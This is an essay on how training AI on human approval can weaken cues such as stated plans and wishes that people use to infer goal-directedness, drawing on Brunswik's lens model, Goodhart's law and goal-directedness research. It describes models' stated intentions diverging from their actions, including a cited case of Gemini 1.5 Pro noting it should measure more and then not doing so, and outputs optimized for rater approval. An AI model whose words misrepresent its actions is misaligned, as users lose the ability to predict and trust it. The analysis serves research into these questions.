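# Why Training AI on Human Approval Weakens the Cues People Use to Recognize Agency

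## The lens model, approval training and Goodhart's law

An agency cue is an observable feature, such as a stated plan or a first-person wish, from which people infer that something has goals. Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to total a column of expenses, and the assistant writes, "I want to get this right, so I will first check the data." A reader may well infer a goal, because people who express a wish and a plan usually want a result and will act to get it. But the assistant is a large language model trained partly on human ratings of its answers. If raters prefer answers with sentences like this one, training makes such sentences more common, whether or not anything else about the system changes.

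How much the sentence still indicates after approval training depends on the link between a visible sign and a hidden property. Egon Brunswik's lens model gives psychologists a framework for studying such links. Goodhart's law, which began as a remark about monetary policy, is the observation that they tend to weaken when people optimize for the sign.

### Brunswik's lens

Brunswik, a psychologist who worked mainly on perception, held that organisms must infer most of what matters to them from individually unreliable cues. The best-known version of his model, from 1952, has a hidden criterion on one side and a judgement on the other. The cues lie between them, like rays that spread from a light source and converge behind a convex lens. In the expenses case, the criterion is goal-directedness, or how far a system's behaviour is organized towards outcomes and adjusts when circumstances change.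 The cues are the wish, the plan and anything else the reader can see, such as a change of course when half the column turns out to be blank. The judgement is the reader's verdict on whether the assistant is trying to achieve something.

Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience*, use the example of an observer guessing a stranger's age to explain the two sides of the lens. Hair colour correlates to some extent with age, and Brunswik called this correlation the cue's ecological validity, or cue validity for short. Cue utilization is how strongly the observer's guesses depend on hair colour. Achievement is the correlation between the guesses and the true ages.

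People's utilization of a cue can differ from its validity. Laubrock notes in *Represented but misread* (2026) that people who try to tell human from AI writing take first-person pronouns and mentions of personal experience as signs of a human author, though these cues are plausible but invalid. The criterion there is authorship, not having goals, but relying heavily on a cue with little validity would be the same mistake in both cases.

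Brunswik did not expect any single cue to be very good. He thought that a well-adjusted organism relies most on its most valid cues and makes up for their weakness by using several that can substitute for one another, as Wolf documents in *Brunswik's original lens model* (2005). Wolf also remarks that someone can produce cues artificially. This matters for using several cues, because a second cue protects a judge only if it does not fail for the same reason as the first. The wish and the plan in the assistant's sentence are two cues produced by the same training, so they may fail together.

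Most psychologists now use the term "ecological validity" differently from Brunswik, to mean how closely an experiment resembles real life. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, attribute the change to a confusion with another of Brunswik's ideas, representative design, in which experimenters sample situations as carefully as they sample people. They regard the newer sense as ill-formed. The article *Ecological Validity and “Ecological Validity”* traces the newer sense to the psychologist Martin Orne and defends both senses, arguing that the validity of the cues in an experiment determines how far its findings apply outside it. Only Brunswik's sense matters for agency cues. A study in which people chat with a real assistant at home closely resembles real life, but the cues in those chats may still have a validity of zero.

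### Validity belongs to a cue in a population

A cue's validity is its correlation with what it indicates across a set of cases, so it has no validity apart from those cases. Brunswik complained about learning experiments in which rats always found food behind a black door and never behind a white one. Door colour predicts food perfectly in that apparatus, but hardly any cue is a perfect predictor in a natural environment, and what the rats learned about door colour would be false there.

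The assistant's sentence works the same way. Suppose that 50 of 100 messages from human bookkeepers announce a check of the data, and that a check follows in 40 of those 50 and in 10 of the other 50. The correlation between announcing and checking is 0.6. Now take 100 outputs from a model whose training has made the announcement routine. Eighty contain it, and a check follows in 40 of those 80 and in 10 of the other 20. The model checks half the time with or without the announcement, so the correlation is zero. The wording is the same as the bookkeepers', but a reader who still takes it to indicate what it did in their messages will be wrong about half the time, as often as if they had guessed. These numbers are invented, and checking data is only a small part of goal-directedness.

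### The lens model equation

Kenneth Hammond, a student of Brunswik's, extended the lens model from perception to clinical judgement in 1955. *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) describes an early study in which ten clinicians estimated the IQ of 78 patients from their responses to Rorschach inkblots. The median correlation between estimate and test score was 0.47. Some clinicians relied on invalid cues and others neglected valid ones, but the four best cues, optimally combined, reached only 0.48, so the clinicians were already close to what those cues allowed. When they also saw transcripts of what the patients had said, the median rose to 0.64.

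In 1964 Hammond and his co-workers put the relation between judge and environment into an equation, which in its simplified form reads:

achievement = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

To use the lens model, an analyst fits two linear regressions to the same cues, one to predict the criterion and the other to predict the judge's verdicts. The terms in the lens model equation compare the two regressions.

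| Term | Definition | In the assistant case |
|---|---|---|
| Re | Multiple correlation between the cues and the criterion | How well all the visible cues together predict goal-directedness |
| Rs | Multiple correlation between the cues and the judgements | How consistently the reader applies a rule to the cues |
| G | Correlation between the predictions of the two regressions | How well the reader's weighting of the cues matches the best weighting |
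| C | Correlation between the errors of the two regressions | Shared non-linear patterns, or cues the analyst left out |

C is small in most tasks. When it is zero, achievement is the product of the other three terms and cannot exceed Re, so the cues limit achievement however skilled or careful the judge is.

For a reader with G = 0.9, Rs = 0.8 and C = 0, achievement is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.50, when the cues predict goal-directedness with an Re of 0.7. If approval training lowers Re to 0.2 and changes nothing else, achievement drops to 0.14. The reader still applies the same rule just as consistently and finds the same sentences just as convincing, so they can't detect the drop from their own judgments alone.

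The example holds G fixed, which assumes that all the cues lose validity in proportion. Training might well make some cues less valid and leave others unchanged. Suppose there are only two cues, the stated plan and responsiveness to changed circumstances, and they are uncorrelated. With C at zero, achievement is the sum, over the cues, of validity times utilization. If each cue has a validity of 0.5 and the reader relies on the plan twice as heavily, with utilizations of 0.72 and 0.36, achievement is 0.54. If the plan's validity then falls to zero while responsiveness keeps its validity, achievement falls to 0.18. Re falls only from 0.71 to 0.5, because responsiveness is still valid. Most of the loss comes from G, which falls from 0.95 to 0.45 because the reader still relies mainly on the plan. Achievement can therefore fall steeply when the cues' joint validity falls only moderately, if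 the cue that fails is the one people rely on most.

Rs might not stay fixed either. In the 1970s, the Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer found that judges become less consistent when the task is less predictable. He attributed this to judges revising their rule to do better, while noisy feedback kept them from seeing whether a revision helped. A reader whose verdicts became less consistent could at least notice the change. But Brehmer's explanation depends on feedback, and someone who chats with an assistant seldom finds out whether it had a goal.

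### How well people do

The largest body of evidence on these terms is Karelaia and Hogarth's (2007) meta-analysis, *Determinants of linear judgment*, which covers 78 papers published between 1954 and 2006, with 259 task environments and almost 320,000 individual judgements. Mean achievement was 0.55 (0.56 over 249 studies in the version published the following year, according to Dhami and Mumpower). G averaged 0.81, Rs 0.80, Re 0.79 and C 0.05. So people are fairly good judges in tasks where the cues are informative.

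Achievement correlated more strongly with G (0.77) and Rs (0.52) than with Re (0.40), and Karelaia and Hogarth conclude that the predictability of the environment explains little of the difference between good and poor performance. This is a weak reason not to worry about cue validity, because average Re was high in the tasks they collected and hardly differed between types of task. Re also sets a mathematical upper limit on achievement, whatever the sample.

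Their data also qualify Brehmer's finding. Consistency was nearly unrelated to predictability across all environments (0.08) and uncorrelated with it in laboratory studies, but the two correlated at 0.52 in 45 field environments. Readers might therefore become less consistent as agency cues become less valid. But the correlation compares different judges on different tasks, so it doesn't show how one judge's consistency changes when the cues in a single task lose validity.

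In the learning studies, judges improved most when experimenters told them the true relations between cues and criterion. Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that telling people the outcome of each judgement, or describing their own decision rule to them, made any difference. A reader of assistant text would therefore need somebody to measure how well a stated plan indicates agency in that population and report the result.

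Calculating achievement requires a measured criterion, and the meta-analysis excluded studies that lacked one. The studies it included compared people's judgments with measures such as IQ scores or accident rates. There is no equally settled measure of goal-directedness in language models, and most measurements of how people judge these systems concern something else, such as the quality or correctness of an answer, or whether the system seems conscious. Without a criterion, researchers can still use what Dhami and Mumpower call the single-system design, which models only the judge's side of the lens. They can learn which cues people use and whether people agree with each other, but they cannot determine achievement, because two readers who both conclude that the assistant wants to get the sums right may be relying on the same worthless cue.

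### Approval training

Approval training means training a model to produce outputs that human raters, or a model of those raters, score highly. It comes late in a model's development. The network first learns to predict large amounts of text, then usually learns to imitate example dialogues. The stages that optimize it for human or AI preferences come after that, as Laubrock outlines. The standard process has four steps.

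The model first produces several outputs for the same prompt, such as four replies to the request about expenses. They differ because the model samples its words with some randomness. One reply may open with the wish to get things right, and another with the total.

People then rate the outputs. The public dataset PRISM gives an idea of the format, although researchers gathered it to study preferences and not to build a particular product. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analyse 29,347 of its responses, which came from 21 models. The 1,396 participants saw up to four answers to the same opening prompt and rated each from 1 to 100. Raters are judges in Brunswik's sense too. As Chen and colleagues point out, they infer qualities such as informativeness from the cues a response offers. Their criterion, however, is how good the answer is. The rating form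 does not ask whether the system has goals, and so an agency cue can raise a score simply because people like reading it. (Which features raters do reward is a matter for evidence.)

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so in the third step developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict them. A common method gives every output a numerical score and adjusts the scores to match the raters' choices. The modelled probability that a rater prefers output A to output B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the outputs' scores. If A scores one point higher than B, this probability is 73%, and if A scores two points higher, it is 88%.

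Judgement researchers were fitting models to people's judgements long before reward models existed. Hammond fitted a regression to each clinician's verdicts on 39 patients and used it to predict that clinician's verdicts on 39 others; the median correlation was 0.85. Such a model is often more accurate than the person it imitates. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, replacing judges with linear models of themselves would have raised mean accuracy from 0.55 to 0.64, because the models apply the same weights every time. Reward models are far more complicated than regressions, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that averaging over many ratings removes some of the raters' inconsistency without correcting the weights they give to cues. If raters overvalue a cue, a reward model that reproduces their judgements faithfully will give it too much weight in every output it scores.

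The fourth step is optimization. In its simplest version, best-of-n selection, the language model generates n candidate answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The number n is a convenient measure of optimization pressure, which is how strongly a process selects for high scores. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 4 candidates scores on average about 1.0 standard deviation above the mean, the best of 16 about 1.8, and the best of 100 about 2.5. Best-of-n doesn't change the language model, but reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimization skips the separate reward model and trains the language model to prefer the better of two candidate answers.

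### Goodhart's law

The score that this procedure maximizes is a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for the intended goal. Goodhart's law is the standard warning about proxies. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart said that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". An unsigned first-person blog post, *Goodhart’s law* (2018), apparently by Goodhart himself, recounts the background. In the early 1970s, central banks trying to control inflation targeted whichever measure of the money supply had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships with income had broken down. The oil shock and a property bust would have weakened them anyway, but the damage seemed worst for the measures that the banks had picked. The post describes the remark, made at a conference in Sydney, as a humorous throwaway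 line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997). Neither wording explains why the regularity collapses. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as the collapse, under optimization, of the statistical relationship between a goal and the proxy used for it. That relationship is the same kind of quantity as Brunswik's ecological validity. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, follow the correlation between goal and measure as the measure is optimized, and prove that the outcome depends on how often very large discrepancies between the two occur. In what they call the weak form of the law, optimizing the measure further becomes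 useless for the goal, and in the strong form it harms the goal.

Agency cues fit this scheme with one adjustment. In approval training, the intended goal is a good answer and the proxy is the reward score. Nobody is trying to maximize or measure goal-directedness. But stating a plan can raise the score, so training can weaken the link between stated plans and goal-directedness. Goodhart's original wording covers this case because it applies to any regularity. Manheim and Garrabrant's definition also covers it if the cue is treated as the proxy and goal-directedness as the goal.

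They distinguish four mechanisms, which Garrabrant had proposed the year before and which often occur together. In *regressional* Goodhart, selecting on a noisy proxy also selects for the noise, so the selected cases are on average worse than their scores suggest. Only a perfect proxy avoids this. In *extremal* Goodhart, selection moves cases into a range where the relation between proxy and goal no longer holds, as might happen with a reply that contains more declarations of intent than any human colleague would write. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and describes the extremal kind as harder to foresee because behaviour changes abruptly.

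*Causal* Goodhart requires an intervention as well as selection. The intervention raises the proxy in a way that does not raise the goal. For example, a teacher can raise pupils' marks by altering them, but the pupils have learned nothing more. Training that adds "I want to get this right" to a system's responses without changing how it does the task would be another example. In *adversarial* Goodhart, an agent with different aims exploits the proxy because someone is using it. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is the story, possibly a legend, that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras.

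## What agency cues indicate, and why they usually work

Each of the four Goodhart mechanisms breaks a link between a sign and what it indicates. Agency cues, such as an assistant writing "I want to get this right", are easy to observe. They are supposed to indicate goal-directedness, but philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what that is and whether anyone can measure it. Their disagreement matters because a sentence can be a good cue to goal-directedness under one definition and a useless cue under another.

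### Being predictable as an agent

People can predict what a thing will do from its physics or its design, which is how they know when an alarm clock will ring. They can also treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act on those beliefs and desires. Dennett (1981) calls this the intentional stance in *True Believers*. He argues that a system has beliefs and desires in the fullest sense if its behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" in this way.

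The strategy works to some extent on clams, thermostats and chess programs, and an electrician once used it to explain to Dennett how to protect a water pump from lightning. But it supports only one or two predictions about a thermostat, compared with thousands about a person. The predictions also have to hold despite disturbances. In a later passage of the essay, quoted in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, Dennett describes patterns in human affairs that persist despite physical disturbances. For example, someone who has promised to come to dinner will probably arrive even if the usual bus isn't running.

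### Measuring goal-directedness from behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain outcome than by guessing at random.

To calculate it, an analyst picks out the system's decisions and an outcome that they can affect, and writes down a utility function, which assigns a value to each possible outcome. This alone does not predict behaviour, because an agent may pursue a goal well or badly. The analyst therefore constructs a family of hypothetical agents, one for every attainable level of success, each behaving as randomly as that level allows. The score comes from the member of the family that best predicts what the system really does:

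MEG = max over p of E[ Σ ( ln p(d) − ln(1/k) ) ]

Here p ranges over the hypothetical agents, and p(d) is the probability that such an agent would make the decision d, given what the system could observe. There are k options, the sum runs over all the decisions, and E is the average over the system's actual behaviour. If there is only one decision, the hypothetical agents choose each option with probability proportional to e^(β × u), where u is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably they pursue the goal.

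MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1. Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting hypothetical agent has β = ln 2 and also goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The average log probability of its predictions is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative.

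The score measures how much evidence there is for a goal, so it tends to be low when the goal is easy to achieve. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small grid world, agents that behaved optimally scored lower, because more behaviors would have succeeded by chance. The choice of outcome matters even more. Any system that behaves deterministically is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions under some utility function, so the researchers consider a language model's score uninformative when the outcome is the text it outputs. In the expenses case, the outcome would have to be something like a correct total, because the sentence announcing a check could not count as evidence that the check happened.

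MEG does not separate trying from ability, since a clumsy mouse that badly wants cheese scores low. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, correct for this by comparing a model with what it could have achieved:

goal-directedness = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the model's average score on a task, R₀ the score from random choices, and R* the score it would reach if it made full use of its own abilities. One task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of their heights. To estimate R*, the researchers test separately how accurately the model can measure a block when that is its only job. If random pairs average 15 cm, the model's measuring skill would allow 17 cm, and its towers average 16.5 cm, its goal-directedness is 0.75. (The numbers are invented.)

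In tests of eight models in March and April 2025, most fell short of full goal-directedness, and all measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. The models ranked in roughly the same order on four tasks, which suggests that the score captures a fairly general property of a model. But the score covers only goals set in the prompt. A model trained to keep its answers short might measure too little because it is pursuing that goal instead.

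*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for agents, describes a scale that explicitly separates a cue from the criterion. The scale comes from Chiappetta and Mahari's test of intentionality, which grades systems partly on whether they keep to a goal when someone tries to redirect them. A system that can restate its goal but is easily redirected reaches only level 1, one step above having no goal.

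### Looking for goals inside the system

Representationalists require more than the right behaviour. In their view, a system has beliefs and desires only if its internal states represent the relevant facts or outcomes and play the right part in producing what it does. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) argues that language models do represent the world by the standards of the leading theories. It leaves open whether models have beliefs and desires, on this view or on Dennett's. Coding agents that break a task into parts, run tests and revise their plans are evidence that models do have them. Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious threat to this idea is instability, because if a small change in the wording of a prompt leads to very different behaviour, it is hard to find one goal that all the behaviour serves.

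Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined the two approaches. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids of up to 15 by 15 squares, and trained small classifiers to reconstruct a map of the grid from the model's internal activity. The maps were coarse, but 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on them. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been correct on the reconstructed one. A purely behavioural test would count these mistakes as evidence against goal-directedness, even though they may come from a wrong map.

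The internal evidence has a weakness too. The model's choices did not change when the researchers altered its internal activity at a single layer, only when they altered all layers at once. So the classifiers can find a map in the model without showing that the model uses it to make choices.

A cue could therefore be valid for one criterion but not another. "I'm heading for the exit" might be good evidence of which outcome a model represents but poor evidence of whether it will get there. Behaviour, especially after circumstances change, is the more useful criterion for someone who wants to know what an assistant will do next. Internal representations are then evidence of how far that behaviour will carry over to new situations.

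### The objection that agency is a matter of interpretation

Dennett's view seems open to the objection that, if having a goal depends on how people interpret a system, a reader who naturally sees the assistant as wanting a correct total is not mistaken. An agency cue could then never appear without agency, because agency would be whatever the cue leads people to see.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, give the most thorough arguments for this kind of scepticism. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any measure only shows how well a chosen model fits a system. A mouse running through a maze to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and all three goals predict the same run. If the maze has no cheese, every way of behaving gets a MEG score of zero, so the score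 can't distinguish a mouse that is searching from one that is wandering. With two mice, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation soon becomes intractable. An assistant's conversation with a user is similar to the case with two mice.

They also doubt that examining a network's internals helps. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and their classifiers could not identify from a network's weights which task it had learned. This result challenges attempts to infer goals from raw weights, but the experiment did not test activity during a task, which Arghal and colleagues used.

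These arguments show that a goal has no single correct description, but a reader's impression can still be wrong, because an interpretation implies predictions. Dennett calls belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon", though he says people can discern it only by using the predictive strategy and seeing how well it works. Someone who concludes from one sentence that the assistant wants a correct total should expect it to carry out the check it announced, notice that half the column is blank, and not make up the missing figures. If all these predictions fail, the interpretation was bad by Dennett's own standard, however natural it seemed.

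In one example from Everitt and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro had to build two towers of roughly equal height. It measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements but would proceed for now, and then built a suboptimal tower. A reader who saw only the remark about multiple measurements would have expected it to work more carefully.

The problem of description also shrinks when circumstances change. "It wants the total to be right" and "it wants the user to be pleased" predict the same behaviour unless the user hopes for a wrong total. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a stable goal of pleasing the user might explain why models behave so differently from one conversation to the next. In that case, a system's statement that it wants something could be a valid cue that it has some goal, but misleading about which goal it has.

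People want to know whether a system has agency mainly so that they know what to expect from it. A sceptic can still define agency as the impression of agency, which makes every judgement correct by definition, but people could then no longer use the word to predict what the system will do.

### The main cues

People need very little to see an agent. In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed viewers an animation of moving triangles and a circle. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the viewers saw pursuit, conflict, fear and escape. Later studies found that simple patterns of motion are enough to suggest goals.

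György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and their colleagues showed in 1995 that one-year-olds are sensitive to efficiency. Infants watched a small circle repeatedly jump over a barrier to reach a larger circle until they lost interest. Once the barrier was removed, they looked longer when the small circle made its familiar jump than when it took a direct route, as if the needless detour surprised them. Infants who had first seen the circle jump without a barrier in the way showed no such difference.

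Both experiments are about perceived agency. The shapes had no goals, so the results show which cues people use but not whether those cues are valid.

Language provides another set of cues. Xiao, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Humanizing Machines*, sort the human-like features of language models into perceptual, linguistic, behavioural and cognitive ones, and note that wording can imply agency or mental states that a model doesn't have. The cues that matter most for judging goals are these:

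| Cue | Example | Why it usually accompanies a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Self-propulsion | An animal sets off without a push | Pursuing something requires an internal source of movement |
| Efficient pursuit | A dog takes the shortest open path to its food | The goal selects the route |
| Contingent response | A cat changes direction when the mouse does | Reaching a moving target requires adjustment |
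| Stated plan | "First I will check the data" | People form plans in order to act on them |
| Stated wish | "I want to get this right" | People ask for what they want in order to get it |
| Self-reflection | "I rushed that last step" | Monitoring one's own work helps to finish it |
| Opinion | "The second method is better" | Preferences guide choices |

### Why the cues are valid among people and animals

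In each of these cases, the process that pursues the goal also produces the cue. The link is closest for motion. A dog's short route to its food is part of the pursuit, so an observer who sees it has already seen some of the behaviour that the cue is taken to indicate, though they may still be wrong about what the dog will do next.

A stated plan is a report, so something has to connect it to action. Among people, several things do. Someone who intends to check the data has usually thought of doing so before starting, and can mention it with almost no effort. People also often have to say what they want in order to get it. Dennett's example is an order for a two-egg mushroom omelette with French bread and a half bottle of white Burgundy, a desire so specific that nobody could attribute it to a person who had not expressed it. He calls a person's "unextorted word" the very best of evidence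 about what they desire. Declaring a desire also gives a man of his word an interest in satisfying exactly that desire.

Even among people, the cue has flaws. Dennett points out that language pushes speakers to state desires more precisely than they had them, as a customer who ordered baked beans would have to if the waiter asked how many. People also lie, change their minds and forget. But a person who keeps announcing checks and never makes them soon loses colleagues' trust, so most people have a reason to keep their statements and actions roughly in line.

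For most of history, only people could hold a varied conversation. Freire and colleagues note that Descartes considered the apt use of words in all sorts of circumstances the only reliable outward sign of thought, and believed no machine or animal could manage it. Everyone who spoke fluently had goals, so listeners could infer goals from speech without asking what produced it. A system that learns to produce the words from human text, without whatever made people say them, removes the basis for that inference.

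People's readiness to see agents does not by itself show that the cues are reliable. Freire and colleagues describe a theory by the anthropologist Stewart Guthrie and the psychologist Justin Barrett that evolution made people too ready to see agents, because failing to notice a predator can be fatal, while mistaking a bush for one wastes only a little effort. If so, people would rely on weak cues even in environments where most alarms were false.

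### Which cues people use when reading a language model

The study that comes closest to measuring how people use such cues in AI text is about consciousness rather than agency. In *Identifying Features That Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-Based AI* (Kang, Yun and colleagues, 2025), three researchers rated 99 passages from conversations with the language model Claude 3 Opus on eight features: self-reflection, logical reasoning, empathy, emotionality, knowledge, fluency, unexpectedness and the expression of a distinct point of view. Then 123 adults in South Korea, who knew that an AI had written the text, rated from 1 to 5 how conscious each passage made the AI seem.

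Kang and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each participant, as Hammond had done for his clinicians. The features predicted the ratings of 82 participants to a statistically significant degree. Among these 82, self-reflection raised the ratings of 39 people and expressed emotion raised those of 35, while displayed knowledge lowered the ratings of 39. Even the most influential cues therefore had a detectable effect on fewer than half of the 82. The participants fell into seven groups with different patterns. For example, one group responded mainly to emotion and another mainly to unexpected remarks.

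The coefficients measure cue utilization but not validity, because the study had no independent measure of consciousness to compare the ratings with. The separate effect of each feature is also somewhat uncertain, because the researchers selected passages from existing conversations and did not vary one feature at a time. A passage in which a model reflects on itself is likely to mention feelings too.

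We also cannot assume that the same cues make a system seem to have goals. As Freire and colleagues explain, people's judgements of minds often divide into agency, which includes planning and self-control, and experience, which includes feeling and consciousness. Displayed knowledge could easily affect the two in opposite ways, since an assistant that recites tax rules may seem more like a competent bookkeeper and less like a being with feelings. Stated wishes and self-reflection more plausibly strengthen both impressions, but Kang and colleagues did not test this.

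Participants who knew more about language models, or used them more often, tended to think it more likely that the AI was conscious, with correlations of 0.34 and 0.31 respectively. These correlations don't show that familiarity causes the belief, since people inclined to see a mind in a chatbot may use it more.

### Validity across people, models and outputs

The validity of an agency cue can be measured in at least three populations, and the results can differ. Researchers can ask whether people who state plans are more goal-directed than people who don't, whether models that often state plans are more goal-directed than models that rarely do, or whether a single model is more goal-directed in the outputs where it states a plan.

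Suppose that model A states a plan in 90 of 100 outputs and completes the task in 80, and that model B states one in 30 and completes 40. Suppose also that neither model completes tasks more often when it has stated a plan. Within each model the cue then has a validity of zero. But if someone mixes the 200 outputs together, the correlation between stating a plan and completing the task is 0.25, because a stated plan makes it more likely that the output came from model A. The cue helps a reader who doesn't know which model wrote the text, and is useless to one who does. (These numbers are invented too, and completing a task is only a rough stand-in for goal-directedness.)

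Models differ in how often they produce agency cues. Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026), in *Not What, But How*, collected about 376,000 questions from the discussion site Reddit and had three models answer them. One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, then labelled all the answers, including its own, for nine human-like features such as expressions of desire, agency and emotion. The three models differed significantly in how they framed their answers. The labels don't show whether models with more of these cues are also more goal-directed. Everitt and colleagues measured goal-directedness, but in eight other models. Even if someone had counted the cues in those eight, a correlation across so few models would have to reach about 0.7 to be statistically distinguishable from zero.

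The choice of population also determines whether it makes sense to ask how valid a cue is, because a cue cannot correlate with something that does not vary. If consciousness is a fixed property that Claude 3 Opus either has or lacks, it is the same in all 99 passages that Kang and colleagues used, so none of the eight text features could be a valid cue to it within that set. Goal-directedness can vary from one output to the next, since a model may carry out a check in one conversation and skip it in another, so we can ask how valid a cue to it is within a single model.

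Most people who use an assistant talk to the same model many times, so they need cues to be valid within that model's outputs, which approval training changes. But their habits of reading these cues come from a lifetime among people, whose stated plans are usually some evidence of what they will do. A drop in validity within one model does not correct those habits, because the cues work as well as ever everywhere else.

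## Which cues approval training rewards

Approval training changes how often a model produces an agency cue only if the cue affects the scores of its outputs. Raters score how good an answer is, not whether the system has goals. The same is true when they pick the best of four responses, as in Community Alignment, a dataset similar to PRISM that *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) describes. A rater could give the same high score to the reply beginning "I want to get this right" whether they believe the assistant cares about the total, merely like its courtesy, or skipped the sentence.

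Any loss of validity is therefore a side effect of selecting for quality, which can make a cue more common, less common or leave its frequency unchanged. Suppose that half of a model's candidate replies state a wish, and that stating one correlates at 0.1 with the reward score. If users see the best of 16 candidates, about 59% of the replies they see will state a wish. At a correlation of −0.1 the share is about 41%, and at zero it stays at half. The effect is the same whatever the reason for the correlation. For example, stating a plan makes a reply longer, so plans would become more common even if raters rewarded only length.

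A cue can also lose validity when it becomes rarer. If developers train a model to deny having feelings, for instance, it will rarely express any, whatever is going on inside it.

Raters reward goal-directedness only when it improves the answer they see. If a rater adds up a column of expenses to check the AI's total, they will mark down a wrong total and so favour whatever work leads to a right one. Otherwise, they can judge the reply only by how it reads.

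### Length, layout and confidence

How a reply reads matters a good deal to raters. Before their conversations in PRISM, participants said how important seven attributes, such as being factual or safe, were to them. Chen and colleagues devised a text measure for each attribute and added five features the survey had not asked about. They then compared answers that the same rater had judged for the same prompt, controlling for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared on the screen.

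Length had the strongest association with ratings, although it wasn't in the survey. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.56 points higher on the 100-point scale. Ratings were also 3.69 points higher for similarity to the prompt and 1.93 points higher for lists and headings, but 2.14 points lower for refusals and AI disclaimers. Cautionary phrases, which were used to measure safety in the text, made almost no difference (0.05 points). Together, the five features missing from the survey explained at least as much of the variation in ratings as the seven designed to match its questions.

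Some of this reflects differences between models, but approval training usually selects among the outputs of one model. The later turns in PRISM are a better guide because participants then compared two samples from the same model. Length still raised scores by 1.84 points, and refusals and disclaimers still lowered them by 0.81.

Raters seem to use length as a cue to quality. They judged longer answers to be more factual and informative, but the density of names and numbers hardly affected that judgment. Asking raters what they value would not have revealed this, because people who said an attribute mattered more to them did not, on average, give more weight to the text measure of that attribute.

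None of the twelve features is an agency cue. The closest is the feature that combines refusals with disclaimers, because a disclaimer like "As an AI, I have no opinions" denies agency. But a refusal also withholds help, and raters might dislike only the lack of help.

In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested 40 traits, some of them closer to agency cues. They used 10,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' replies, and had another language model decide which reply showed more of each trait. To measure a trait's strength, they in effect took the number of comparisons won by the reply with more of the trait, subtracted the number it lost, and divided by the total number of comparisons.

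Replies with more confident statements won 10 more of every 100 comparisons than they lost. The margin was similar for replies that seemed more factually correct (11) and larger for more verbose replies (16) and those with more structured formatting (17). Replies that acknowledged more limitations or uncertainty lost 5 more of every 100 than they won. Personal pronouns and expressed emotion were also among the 40 traits measured, but neither was in the top five or bottom five, so their margins were between −3 and +10.

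Confidence is related to stating an opinion, and acknowledging limitations to self-reflection. If these results carry over to the cues, the votes slightly favour assistants that sound sure of their views and slightly disfavour those that comment on their own shortcomings. But Findeis and colleagues point out that a correlation with votes does not show that voters were responding to the trait. Confident replies might also be longer or more accurate, which could explain the votes. Chen and colleagues cite a study by Hosking and co-workers (2024) in which people judged assertive responses to be more factual than they were, so at least part of the advantage may come from the wording.

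### Human-like tone

An assistant that speaks of its wishes sounds more like a person, and one might expect raters to enjoy that. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, found the opposite. They used GPT-2, an older language model, to estimate how probable a text is after "he said" or "she said" compared with "it said":

human-like tone = ln [ P(he or she said + text) / P(it said + text) ]

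"Hello!" gets a positive score, and computer code gets a negative one. Language-model outputs with high scores tend to use personal pronouns, especially "I", and express warmth.

Cheng and colleagues applied the measure to more than 400,000 examples from five preference datasets. In all five, the preferred responses had a less human-like tone on average. The differences were small. The largest was in PRISM, where preferred responses were about 4% less human-like on this scale.

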